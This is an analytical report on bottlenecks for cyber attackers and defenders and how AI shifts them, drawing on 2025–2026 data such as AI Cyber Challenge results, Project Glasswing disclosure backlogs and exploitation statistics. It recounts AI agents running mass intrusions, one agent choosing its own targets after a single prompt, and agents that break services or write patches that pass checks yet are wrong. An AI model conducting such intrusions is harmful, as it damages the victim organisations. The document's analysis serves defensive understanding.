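One way to test whether a stage is a bottleneck is to remove some of it and see how output changes. Something close to this happened to sellers of counterfeit goods who advertised by spam email. By 2011, researchers had ordered goods from these sellers and traced the payments. The 76 orders for which they received payment data went through just 13 banks, and three of those banks served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam in the study. Sellers could replace domain names and web hosting cheaply, but arranging a new bank took days or weeks, and few banks wanted the business.

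Brand owners and card networks then began to complain to the banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), by some of the same researchers, followed 40 sales programmes over two years. It examined what happened after each merchant account went out of use, comparing 48 accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not.

| What happened to the next order | Accounts without complaints | Accounts with complaints |
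|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through at a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but the share that stopped taking payments rose only from 18% to 21%. For counterfeit software, complaints raised the share with no further successful order from 18% to 38%, although the 38% is only six of sixteen accounts. For medicines, the share was 13% with complaints and 18% without.

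McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because the brand owner went after every seller and every new account. One forum member wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed," meaning the programmes that sold pirated software. Sellers of medicines mostly found other banks, but they still lost money and orders. Losing an account could cost them more than $1 million in funds the bank had withheld. After one programme began asking new customers for photo identification, a marketer said that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

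Banking was a binding constraint for the software sellers, and an AI that wrote better spam could not have replaced the missing bank. For the medicine sellers, banking was more of an expense. The two groups faced different limits even though they were in the same trade and used the same kind of payment system, so general claims about what limits "cybercriminals" should be made with care.

### Why attackers leave most published flaws unused

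Publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities normally get a number in a catalogue called CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports 100,222 for the year by 13 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025. The first figure comes from VulnCheck, a security firm that also tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use. VulnCheck finds that the share exploited has held steady at about 1.4%.

The 1.4% figure in VulnCheck's half-yearly reports is the number of flaws that attackers were first seen using in a period, divided by the number published in that period. People often read it as the share of new flaws that get exploited, but many of the exploited flaws are old. VulnCheck (2026) recorded 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, of which 47.7% had a 2025 CVE number. That is 422 flaws, or about 1% of the year's new flaws, as CyberScoop reported.

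If the share of flaws that are exploited stays steady while the total doubles, attackers are using twice as many flaws. At 1.4% of 100,222, the number of exploited flaws would be about 1,400, well above the 884 of 2025. But Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, listed only 674 for the first eight months of 2026. Either exploitation rose sharply in the autumn or the November figure repeats the one for the first half of the year.

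Over a longer period, the share fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025 and 1.4% for the first half of 2026. Part of the fall is unrelated to attackers. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which is one reason Zero Day Clock shows the two counts only side by side and never as a ratio. VulnCheck was also assigning numbers to a backlog of older flaws, as the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) notes.

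The plain counts are more useful. Garrity found that published flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%. Attackers began exploiting about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). If a shortage of published flaws had been holding attackers back, the number exploited should have grown with the supply.

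Perhaps attackers already had enough exploits. VulnCheck counted exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025, about 25 times the number of flaws that attackers used that year. Much of that code doesn't work, and some of it is fake. But even if four exploits in five were useless, the rest would cover five times as many flaws as attackers used. An attacker also needs only one way into each system. More than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, became public in November 2026. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes more than 1,000 attacks on decoy copies of the program over 23 days, in which the attackers used eight flaws, six of them new.

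Attackers may also be limited by a scarcity of worthwhile targets. A criminal has little use for a flaw in a program that few people run or that protects nothing of value. The 2026 figures fit this explanation as well, since a third of the newly exploited flaws were in systems for managing websites, which are very common and open to the internet. OpenEMR fits it too, because its users hold patient records, and attackers were using five of its new flaws within a day of publication.

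The third explanation is a shortage of labour. Somebody has to turn each flaw into a reliable attack, find out who runs the program, break in and decide what to do next. Murphy and Stone's view that attackers are short of skilled labour rather than vulnerable targets fits this explanation. Unlike the other two explanations, this one implies that cheaper labour would increase exploitation even if nobody found another flaw.

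Something like that may have happened during 2026. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By the end of September, Google's threat researchers had counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). That is a rise of about 67% in the monthly rate. Google attributed it to attackers quickly turning dangerous flaws into working attacks, not to a surge in new zero-days. Google's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's and covers different months, so the difference between VulnCheck's 10% rise and Google's 67% is hard to interpret.

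Attackers as a group seem to have had more published flaws than they could use, and the explanation that they lacked the labour to use them looks stronger than it did in the spring. Most flaws in obscure programs will never matter, probably because too few targets run those programs. These counts can't show whether particular gangs are short of *unpublished* flaws, which they would need to attack a well-run bank that installs every fix within days.

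### Intrusion limited by labour

Breaking into a network often takes less time than what follows. The intruder then has to learn how the network is laid out, gain control of more machines, find the valuable data and avoid notice. For a long time, people did most of this work by hand, and each person could properly handle only a few networks at once. A gang with four such people and access to two hundred networks has a backlog. A model that is better at finding flaws would only add to the backlog by giving the gang access to more networks. AI agents that can do the manual work would let the gang start clearing it.

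An attack on users of PaperCut, a program that manages printing, shows how quickly an attacker could develop a working attack with AI's help by September 2026. PaperCut released fixes for two serious flaws on 27 August, when attackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026). GreyNoise (2026), a firm that runs decoy systems to watch attackers, traced the work of one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, who started with an empty workspace on 31 August and used AI to help develop and test the attack. It worked against a real victim in just under four hours, and the attacker gained full administrator control of that victim's network about two hours later.

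The next day, the attacker ran hundreds of AI agents on OpenAI's Codex software, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had broken into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education, where PaperCut has many customers.

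The agents were less successful in the later stages, collecting passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the servers and gaining full control of only 12 victims' networks. They took between 5 and 144 minutes to gain control of those 12 networks.

GreyNoise gives two reasons for the gap. Ordinary precautions stopped some of the attempts, and the attacker left many of the break-ins alone for days. It isn't clear whether the attacker planned to demand ransoms, steal data or sell the access. The agents greatly increased the number of networks this attacker could enter, but the attacker then had a backlog too. An assessor would report a very large gain from AI by counting break-ins, but could not yet report any gain by counting completed crimes.

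Supervision may have been part of the problem. The attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on that list, including China and Kazakhstan. Criminals in the region often avoid targets in certain countries so they don't attract the local police. Agents that ignore this rule create that risk for the attacker, and adding more agents won't remove it.

Not all of the 440 break-ins count as uplift, because a skilled attacker with a conventional script could probably have reached many of the same servers. Automated attacks are much older than AI agents, and the WannaCry worm spread around the world in 2017 without them. AI clearly sped up the preparation, which took place within four days of the fixes, and helped the attack get past surprises. When the attack software failed partway through, the agents found the bug, repaired it and carried on.

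A smaller case suggests that once attackers have plenty of labour, they are limited by the supply of vulnerable machines. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a recovered log in which an AI agent chose its own targets after a single human prompt. The agent gave up on one product after finding 84 live installations, with "exploitable probably 0", and looked for products with more users. Ordinary good configuration stopped the agent, which could have done more work but ran out of machines it could exploit.

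### States, organised crime and novices

The evidence supports a rough comparison of three kinds of attacker. The entries are judgements about typical cases, so a particular agency or gang may differ.

| Attacker | Likely binding constraint | Where AI helps most | What probably binds next |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Skilled people's time on chosen targets | Preparing exploits, studying targets, running several intrusions at once | Making use of what it steals without being noticed |
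| Organised crime | Labour after the break-in, or collecting the money | Working through networks it has already entered | Collecting and laundering payments |
| Novice | Know-how at several stages at once | Doing the technical stages for them | Badly protected targets, then the money |

A state agency that wants one ministry's email has to prepare for that ministry's particular systems, because it can't switch to an easier victim. The cost estimates by Rodriguez and colleagues emphasize weaponization and reconnaissance, so they probably describe states better than other attackers. States can also afford most inputs, which is the condition under which cost shares are a good guide. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations at once, with AI agents doing some 80 to 90% of the work. The group presumably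 lacked the people to run that many intrusions without agents. It may soon lack analysts to read what the agents collect, although AI can help with that too.

Criminal groups can usually choose their victims. If one company is well protected, they try another, so published flaws and stolen passwords are enough for many of them. Some depend on secret flaws. According to VulnCheck, 56.4% of the vulnerabilities tied to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered because attackers were already using them as zero-days, and about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The ransomware gangs weren't necessarily the first to use them. Still, gangs that write or buy their own exploits are the most like the gang short of flaws in the worked example, and a better flaw-finding model could help them a good deal. Other gangs gain from agents that do the work after the break-in, until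 they can't collect or launder any more money.

Novices can do almost nothing at several stages of an attack, so a tool that helps with only one stage is almost useless to them. A general agent that handles all of those stages could take a novice from no attacks to a few. That uplift is infinite as a ratio, so it makes more sense to count the additional attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which lets attackers do more, faster. Novices mainly stand to gain capability uplift, while organised criminals mainly stand to gain throughput uplift.

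Florêncio and Herley pointed out that if anyone can steal passwords, doing so will pay about as well as any other unskilled job. The same is likely to be true of break-ins that anyone can order from an AI agent. They also regarded the shift from hacking for sport to hacking for money as good news, because getting away with money is far harder than "simply smashing things up". Attackers who only want to do damage, such as a novice wiping a hospital's records or a state turning off a power grid, don't need a money mule, bank or launderer.

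## What limits defenders, and which limits AI relieves

Defenders' work leaves more records than attackers'. Software projects publish their fixes, scanning companies count the machines that still lack them, and researchers can test AI on real flaws without breaking the law. Recent evidence covers all four stages of the defender's chain.

### Finding flaws

Until recently, finding flaws depended on a few experts who had time to read code. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, tested how far AI could replace them. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together, they found 54 (86%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figure was 37%.

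The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credited a single system with finding 77% of the planted flaws. That figure matches the combined result of all seven systems under DARPA's original count of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA later corrected to 63.

Keeping such a system running is difficult in itself. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final, found that stability accounted for most of the gap in scores. The network analyser Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once the systems had prepared it for testing, which may have stopped two of the leading teams from scoring further. Zhang and colleagues think a system that applied fairly basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

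Finding flaws has since become easier, and in 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing found them in bulk. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

### Confirming them

Confirming a reported flaw takes someone who knows the software, so expert time is scarce here too. The Center for Internet Security blames backlogs for the closure of two programmes for reporting flaws, one for the data-transfer tool cURL and the other HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty.

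AI helps defenders a good deal when its bug reports include proof, because a maintainer has much less to check with an input that crashes the program than with only a written description. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge could submit such an input together with a patch that stopped the crash. Of the 99 bundles of linked evidence they submitted, 91 were correct, and seven of the eight failures came from a bad patch.

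The systems were worse at rejecting false alarms. The organisers sent the teams 13 warnings from code-scanning tools, of which eight were real and five were false. Two teams let a language model judge every warning and got ten and nine right, hardly better than the eight they would have got by calling them all real. Three other teams relied mainly on matching each warning to a crash their system had already produced. This could confirm a real warning, but it couldn't show that a warning was false, because the system might have failed to find the crash. Thirteen warnings are too few for a precise estimate, and the models dated from mid-2025.

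Once a flaw is confirmed, someone must decide how soon to deal with it. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to deciding which ones matter, and that standard severity scores have become worse at predicting what attackers will exploit. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities in their products "without delay". Because the law ties these duties to a risk assessment, Mayoral-Vilches expects manufacturers with too many findings to comply by documenting a sensible order for handling them. AI can help set that order, for instance by checking whether a company has switched on the feature that contains the flaw.

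### Writing a fix that keeps the program working

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge patched 43 (80%) of the 54 planted flaws they found. That was 68% of all the flaws planted, up from 25% in the semifinal. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. That is not the average cost of a patch, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* also counts tasks that only prove a flaw exists. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched.

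The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, with patches for 11, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. So the systems patched only about half of these flaws.

A patch can stop an attack and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Anthropic's Claude Code, using a model from early 2025. For about $120 in model fees, it wrote 53 patches that passed every automatic check. It took experts a person-week to check them by hand, and they rejected 20. Among the bad patches from Claude Code and a second, simpler agent, one gave an image the wrong colours along its edges, and several stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. Two of the more accurate competition systems did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong.

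Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured the same problem with newer models. They collected 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects and asked AI to fix each one. On each fix, they ran the project's existing tests plus a new test the developers had written when they fixed the bug.

| Model | Stops the known crash | Passes the project's existing tests | Passes the developers' new test |
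|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' test. A bug in PHP, a programming language for websites, shows how this can happen. A function that produces a range of numbers crashed when given a number and an empty list. One possible patch makes the function refuse any mixture of types. This stops the crash and passes all the old tests, but PHP is designed to let people mix numbers with text, so the patch could break websites that rely on doing so.

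A patch that fails the developers' test may be secure but unacceptable. The existing tests caught few of these problems, so someone who knows what the program should do has to write a new test or read the patch. The pass rate on the developers' tests rose by 17 percentage points over the three models, and later models have probably raised it further.

Suppose a volunteer maintainer has ten hours a week and needs five hours to write a fix or two hours to review one. Without AI, she finishes two fixes a week. If AI writes all the fixes, she can review five a week, and if a third of them are bad, she ends up with about 3.3 good ones. Her uplift is only about 1.7 times, even though AI has cut her writing time to zero, because review time now limits her output.

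Later repair systems try to improve patches before a person sees them. Kumushi, the system in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), first runs the program to find where the defect begins, then points the language model at that part of the code. On 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, it did about as well as a leading commercial coding agent in automatic checks, but experts who compared the patches found that Kumushi had fixed the underlying cause more often. That should save reviewers time, although finding the difference still required expert review.

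### Installing the fix

Before installing an update, an organisation often has to test it alongside its other software, get approval and find a time when the service can stop. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* shows how slow this can be, even for some of the most urgent fixes. It tracks flaws from a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

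The first three rows below come from the 2026 edition, which covers more than 13,000 organisations, as reported in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The last two come from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), an account by Qualys, a security firm that supplied Verizon with patching data. An instance is one occurrence of a flaw, for example on a single unpatched laptop.

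| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogued flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix a flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days |
| Catalogued flaws to patch at the median organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Instances still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Total instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |

Multiplying the number of flaws by the share fixed gives about four complete fixes per organisation in both years, even though the number of flaws rose. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but the result matches what the minimum rule predicts when installation is the bottleneck.

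Abbasi's figures look more encouraging. Organisations closed about 216 million instances within 28 days in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025, a rise of 59%, though the load grew by 78%. One explanation for the more encouraging figures is that some machines are much easier to update than others. A company can update the browser on a thousand laptops overnight, closing a thousand instances, while one hard-to-update server keeps the flaw from counting as completely fixed. This would also explain why Abbasi's median time from detection to closure, apparently for single instances, is only nine days, against Verizon's 43 days for whole flaws.

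Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on human triage, approvals and scheduled maintenance. CISO Platform, summarising the report, says that even strong programmes leave 60% to 70% of instances open after a week. But by Abbasi's own account, organisations got faster in 2023 and again in 2024 before slipping back, so the limit can't be entirely constant. Qualys also sells automated patching, which it presents as the way past the limit.

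Patching was a problem before the surge in AI-found flaws. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, and that exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time. The data ends in October 2025, before AI-assisted vulnerability research took off, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*.

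The effect of staff shortages is harder to judge. Murphy and Stone report a lack of security workers in many countries and expect hiring to get harder if a wave of attacks sends many companies looking for the same people. Their survey evidence on staffing dates largely from 2021, before today's AI tools. They also cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Some of the rest may update automatically without a written policy, but many have probably never made updating a priority. More technicians wouldn't help much in a company whose managers won't let them interrupt a service to install updates.

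### AI on a live machine

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on working machines instead of source code, in 23 matches between two AI teams on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. Each team had one agent attacking the other team's machine and another defending its own. The machines were identical, and all four agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points when their services stopped working.

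| Result | Share of 46 team runs | Compared with attackers' 28.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 28.3% | |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% | Significantly higher (p = 0.019) |
| Defender patched and kept all services running | 23.9% | No significant difference (p = 0.81) |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 15.2% | No significant difference (p = 0.21) |

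The defenders lost their lead as soon as they had to keep services running, before the researchers also required them to stop every intrusion. In 14 of the 25 runs in which an agent patched something, the machine did not stay fully available. Some agents changed settings unrelated to the flaw, including those for remote login. Twelve matches were draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from an attacker capturing anything. The other eight went to the team that had lost less service time.

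The 54.3% is the share of runs in which the agent fixed at least one vulnerability, not the share of vulnerabilities patched. Attack and defence were also very different tasks, since defenders started with full administrator access and attackers with only a network address. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the two sides were equal, because with 46 runs the true gap between getting in and patching safely could be anywhere from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. People also stepped in to redirect some of the agents. Balassone and colleagues include staff of Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, although the result gives little support for leaving that software unsupervised on a hospital server.

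A real organisation would normally have more than 15 minutes and could first test a patch on a spare copy of the machine. That would prevent many of these failures, but this kind of testing makes patching slow.

### Code, machines and devices that nobody covers

Patching figures cover only the flaws and machines that somebody is tracking. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, lists 950 of them, and patches 98% of those. That leaves 19 listed machines unpatched, plus 50 that the company has forgotten. Patching the 19 would still leave the 50 forgotten machines, which are most of the problem.

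Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, lost data on about 148 million people in 2017 because of a forgotten machine. Murphy and Stone write that the company began patching a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, as soon as it received a warning in March. It finished within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and the company took 76 days to notice. An earlier internal audit had recommended a complete inventory of machines. AI could help by reading network traffic and system logs to find forgotten machines, though each company would have to fit the tool to its own systems.

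Unreviewed code is a different gap, which AI can narrow quickly. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers with almost no budget for security reviews. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge analysed 54 million lines of code, far more than those volunteers could read. But most of the systems needed small test programs, prepared in advance, to feed inputs into the software. The organisers left five projects out of the scoring because those projects had none.

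Some devices can't receive a fix even when the flaw is widely known. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had a simple fix, and many users of web servers and browsers installed it quickly. Users of industrial controllers and network equipment had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, so their devices never got an update. AI can write a patch for such a device, but somebody still needs the source code and the means and authority to install the patch.

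### Organisations that adopt technology late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (August 2025) is about what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", companies that run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. Until recently, this could be a reasonable gamble, because attackers were short of skilled labour and a company of no special interest could expect to be left alone.

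AI makes it riskier to delay patching. With agents doing more of the work, smaller victims become worth attacking, and investigators have fewer of the attackers' personal habits to trace. AI also shortens the time between when a flaw is announced and when a working attack exists. One researcher used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the projects' public code to exploit several serious published flaws within hours. A company that once got away with patching after two months may now need to patch within days.

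Murphy and Stone expect the defensive benefits of AI to reach these companies slowly. A tool that reviews code works in much the same way everywhere, because most programmers use the same few languages, but a tool that watches a network or lists machines has to fit each company's own mix of systems. Companies that wait until after an attack may also be unable to improve quickly, however much they spend. Equifax had spent two years carrying out a plan to modernise its security before its breach, but still hadn't met several important goals.

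They also deny that writing fixes is the bottleneck for most systems. They cite Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, which says that 96.9% of the flaws it reported were fixed within its 90-day deadline, including a possible extension. This is persuasive for the large vendors that receive many of Project Zero's reports. It is much weaker evidence about a volunteer who suddenly receives hundreds of reports, and the paper is dated on this point.

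The prediction of many more attacks depends on attackers being short of labour, which the 2026 evidence mostly supports. The claim about defenders also fits Verizon's figures, but they are averages and don't show which companies are behind or why. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that late adopters should gain indirectly when their suppliers ship software with fewer flaws. They expect AI review of new code to favour defenders in the long run, but most of the code now in use was written before AI could review it.

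### AI also writes fixes and handles alerts

A hospital can use AI for more than finding flaws. The same model can discard duplicate reports, write patches, draft tests and look through the thousands of alerts that security software produces, most of which are harmless. Staff who spend less time on alerts can help with updates. A weakness measured in 2025 may not last, since the patching rate in the AI Cyber Challenge rose from 25% to 68% in a year.

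There is some evidence that this already happens. Woodward and Rogoyski say companies that monitor customers' networks report cutting investigations from hours to minutes. They also cite IBM's 2024 study of data breaches, in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security lost on average over $2 million less per breach and contained intrusions faster. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a serious flaw in SQLite that only attackers knew about, in time for a patch before they could use it.

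AI could also reduce the need for permission to install updates. Managers require approval because updates sometimes break things. If AI made updates more reliable and tested them better, organisations could install more of them automatically, as phones already do. A better model would then eventually relieve the installation stage, even if it were never used on the hospital's own machines.

This argument is probably right about alerts and about vendors that already update automatically, but the evidence on staff is weaker than it looks. The companies that report faster investigations are selling the service, and organisations that buy a lot of security AI are likely to have more money and better security anyway. Neither result comes from an experiment that gave AI to some teams and not to others. A faster investigation also doesn't necessarily free anyone to install updates, because the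 person who reads alerts at night may not be allowed to restart a server on a hospital ward.

People have good reason to keep requiring permission for repairs while a third of apparently successful patches fail the developers' tests and AI agents break services as they work. Organisations could come to trust the agents more as the failure rate falls, but each will want to see it fall on its own systems.

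Access can also limit defenders. In June 2026 the US government required licences for foreigners to use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone, interrupting businesses that had built them into their daily work. International access to the more widely used model returned only on 1 July.

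### Four kinds of defender

Current AI helps defenders most with finding flaws and drafting fixes. It helps a fair amount with confirming flaws and handling alerts, but less with testing, because someone still has to know how the program should behave. It helps little with getting permission to interrupt operations, and it can't replace old hardware. How much a defender benefits depends on which of these jobs they do.

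| Defender | Likely binding constraint | What AI relieves | What probably binds next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor with automatic updates | Finding flaws, or engineers' time to fix them | Both | Testing before release |
| Volunteer maintainer | Time to check reports and patches | Writing patches, and confirmation if reports come with proof | Reviewing patches |
| Organisation running other people's software | Permission to interrupt services, and testing | Alerts, inventory and the order of work | Awkward machines and slow suppliers |
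| Operator of old equipment | No available fix, or no safe way to install one | Monitoring and choosing protective measures | Money and time to replace the equipment |

Among defenders, a vendor that installs its own updates probably gains the most from a better tool for finding flaws, because it controls every step from finding a flaw to installing the fix. It most resembles the hypothetical software vendor whose output rose fivefold. It still has to test carefully, since a bad update could reach every customer at once.

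Volunteer maintainers gain from extra bug reports only if those reports are easy to handle. When Le and colleagues gave the AI a readable program that triggered the bug, the share of Go bugs whose crash it stopped rose from 69% to 95%, but the share it fixed well enough to pass the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%. Proof of a flaw therefore helps much more with stopping the crash than with understanding the design. The systems that won the AI Cyber Challenge also cost hundreds of dollars per project to run on rented cloud computers, and Zhang and colleagues say that small teams need cheaper versions that run on one machine.

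An organisation that runs other people's software usually can't write the fix for a flaw, so AI mainly helps it choose which fixes to install first. Some organisations already do this well. In 2025, organisations patched 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA added those flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share patched early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

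Operators of old equipment may have to leave a flaw in place and make it harder to exploit. In Federal News Network's *AI is about to overwhelm cyber defenses for one simple reason*, Doug Britton of RunSafe Security, which sells such protections, recommends blocking a whole class of flaws at once. He says about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft catalogues each year involve mistakes in handling memory, so one kind of protection could cover many of them. Defenders wouldn't have to find each flaw first.

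AI can also guard a device whose flaw hasn't been fixed. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for Alias Robotics, reports that the company's AI agent contained attacks on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, and that the same attacks took over both machines completely when the agent was absent. An infusion pump may not have room for such an agent, in which case the hospital would have to run it elsewhere on the network. An attacker who got past the agent could still exploit the flaw.

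## What happened when AI multiplied vulnerability discovery in 2026

In 2026, AI models began finding vulnerabilities far faster than humans had, while most defenders still had about as many people to check reports, write patches and install them. This was an unplanned test of what had been limiting each defender. If it had been a shortage of findings, the number of flaws the defender fixed should have risen sharply. Otherwise, a backlog should have built up.

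### Project Glasswing, stage by stage

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not yet willing to release publicly, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can follow only the open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software quietly.

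Each finding starts as a candidate, a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked. One of six security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer, who then has to write and release a patch. Anthropic sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with the number of findings at each stage and a ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report.

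| Open-source scan | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), from a June review by VulnCheck that counted the 27, and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that copied the dashboard's text. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The 2,300 is the rounded sum of 202 fixed findings and 2,096 that maintainers had received but not fixed. The 217 comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

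By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws rated high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Anthropic arranged for a foundation to help maintainers process reports, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

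Most candidates had not reached a maintainer by 2 November. The security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966, or 17%, and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of those had gone on to a maintainer. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many were real flaws it had not yet reported for lack of capacity. It calls human checking "the rate limiting step".

Anthropic's own checking was therefore a bottleneck too. VulnCheck divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates and gets 0.6%, but maintainers can't be blamed for not fixing bugs that were never reported to them. Dividing the dashboard's 629 patches by the 5,087 reports gives 12%, which is a fairer measure of how often reports led to patches.

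### More reports, but not more patches

In the autumn, Anthropic let more findings reach maintainers unchecked. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes a scanner, launched on 8 October, that maintainers can request for their own projects if they are willing to check the results themselves. By then Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all its findings.

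The figures in the table imply that Anthropic sent maintainers about 50 reports a week between 22 May and Garrity's count, and about 300 a week between that count and 2 November. There were 21 to 27 new patches a week in both periods, depending on whether Garrity's figures date from his 8 September article or from a dashboard update in late August.

Reports increased sixfold while patches hardly increased, as the minimum rule predicts if maintainers' time is the binding constraint. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many of the new reports were only a few weeks old and their patches may still have been in progress. The unchecked reports were probably also worse on average, so maintainers had to spend more time on each real flaw.

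Some delay is normal, because by long-standing convention researchers wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, and maintainers often use much of that time. But by 2 November, every report sent before 22 May was more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true share could be higher if some patches went uncounted or if Anthropic later withdrew many of the early reports. Still, 39% is far below the 96.9% of flaws that Google's Project Zero says were fixed by its deadline, mostly by large vendors.

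Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can only include flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

The number of reports doesn't explain everything. KIberblick, a German technology site, runs a much smaller AI search for flaws in open-source software. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, or eight per project, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, or about seven and a half per project, so its average was no higher than KIberblick's. One difference is that KIberblick checks every finding and includes a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. KIberblick is promoting its own service and may have picked unusually responsive projects, but its result suggests that careful checking by the sender can save maintainers a lot of time.

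### Firefox

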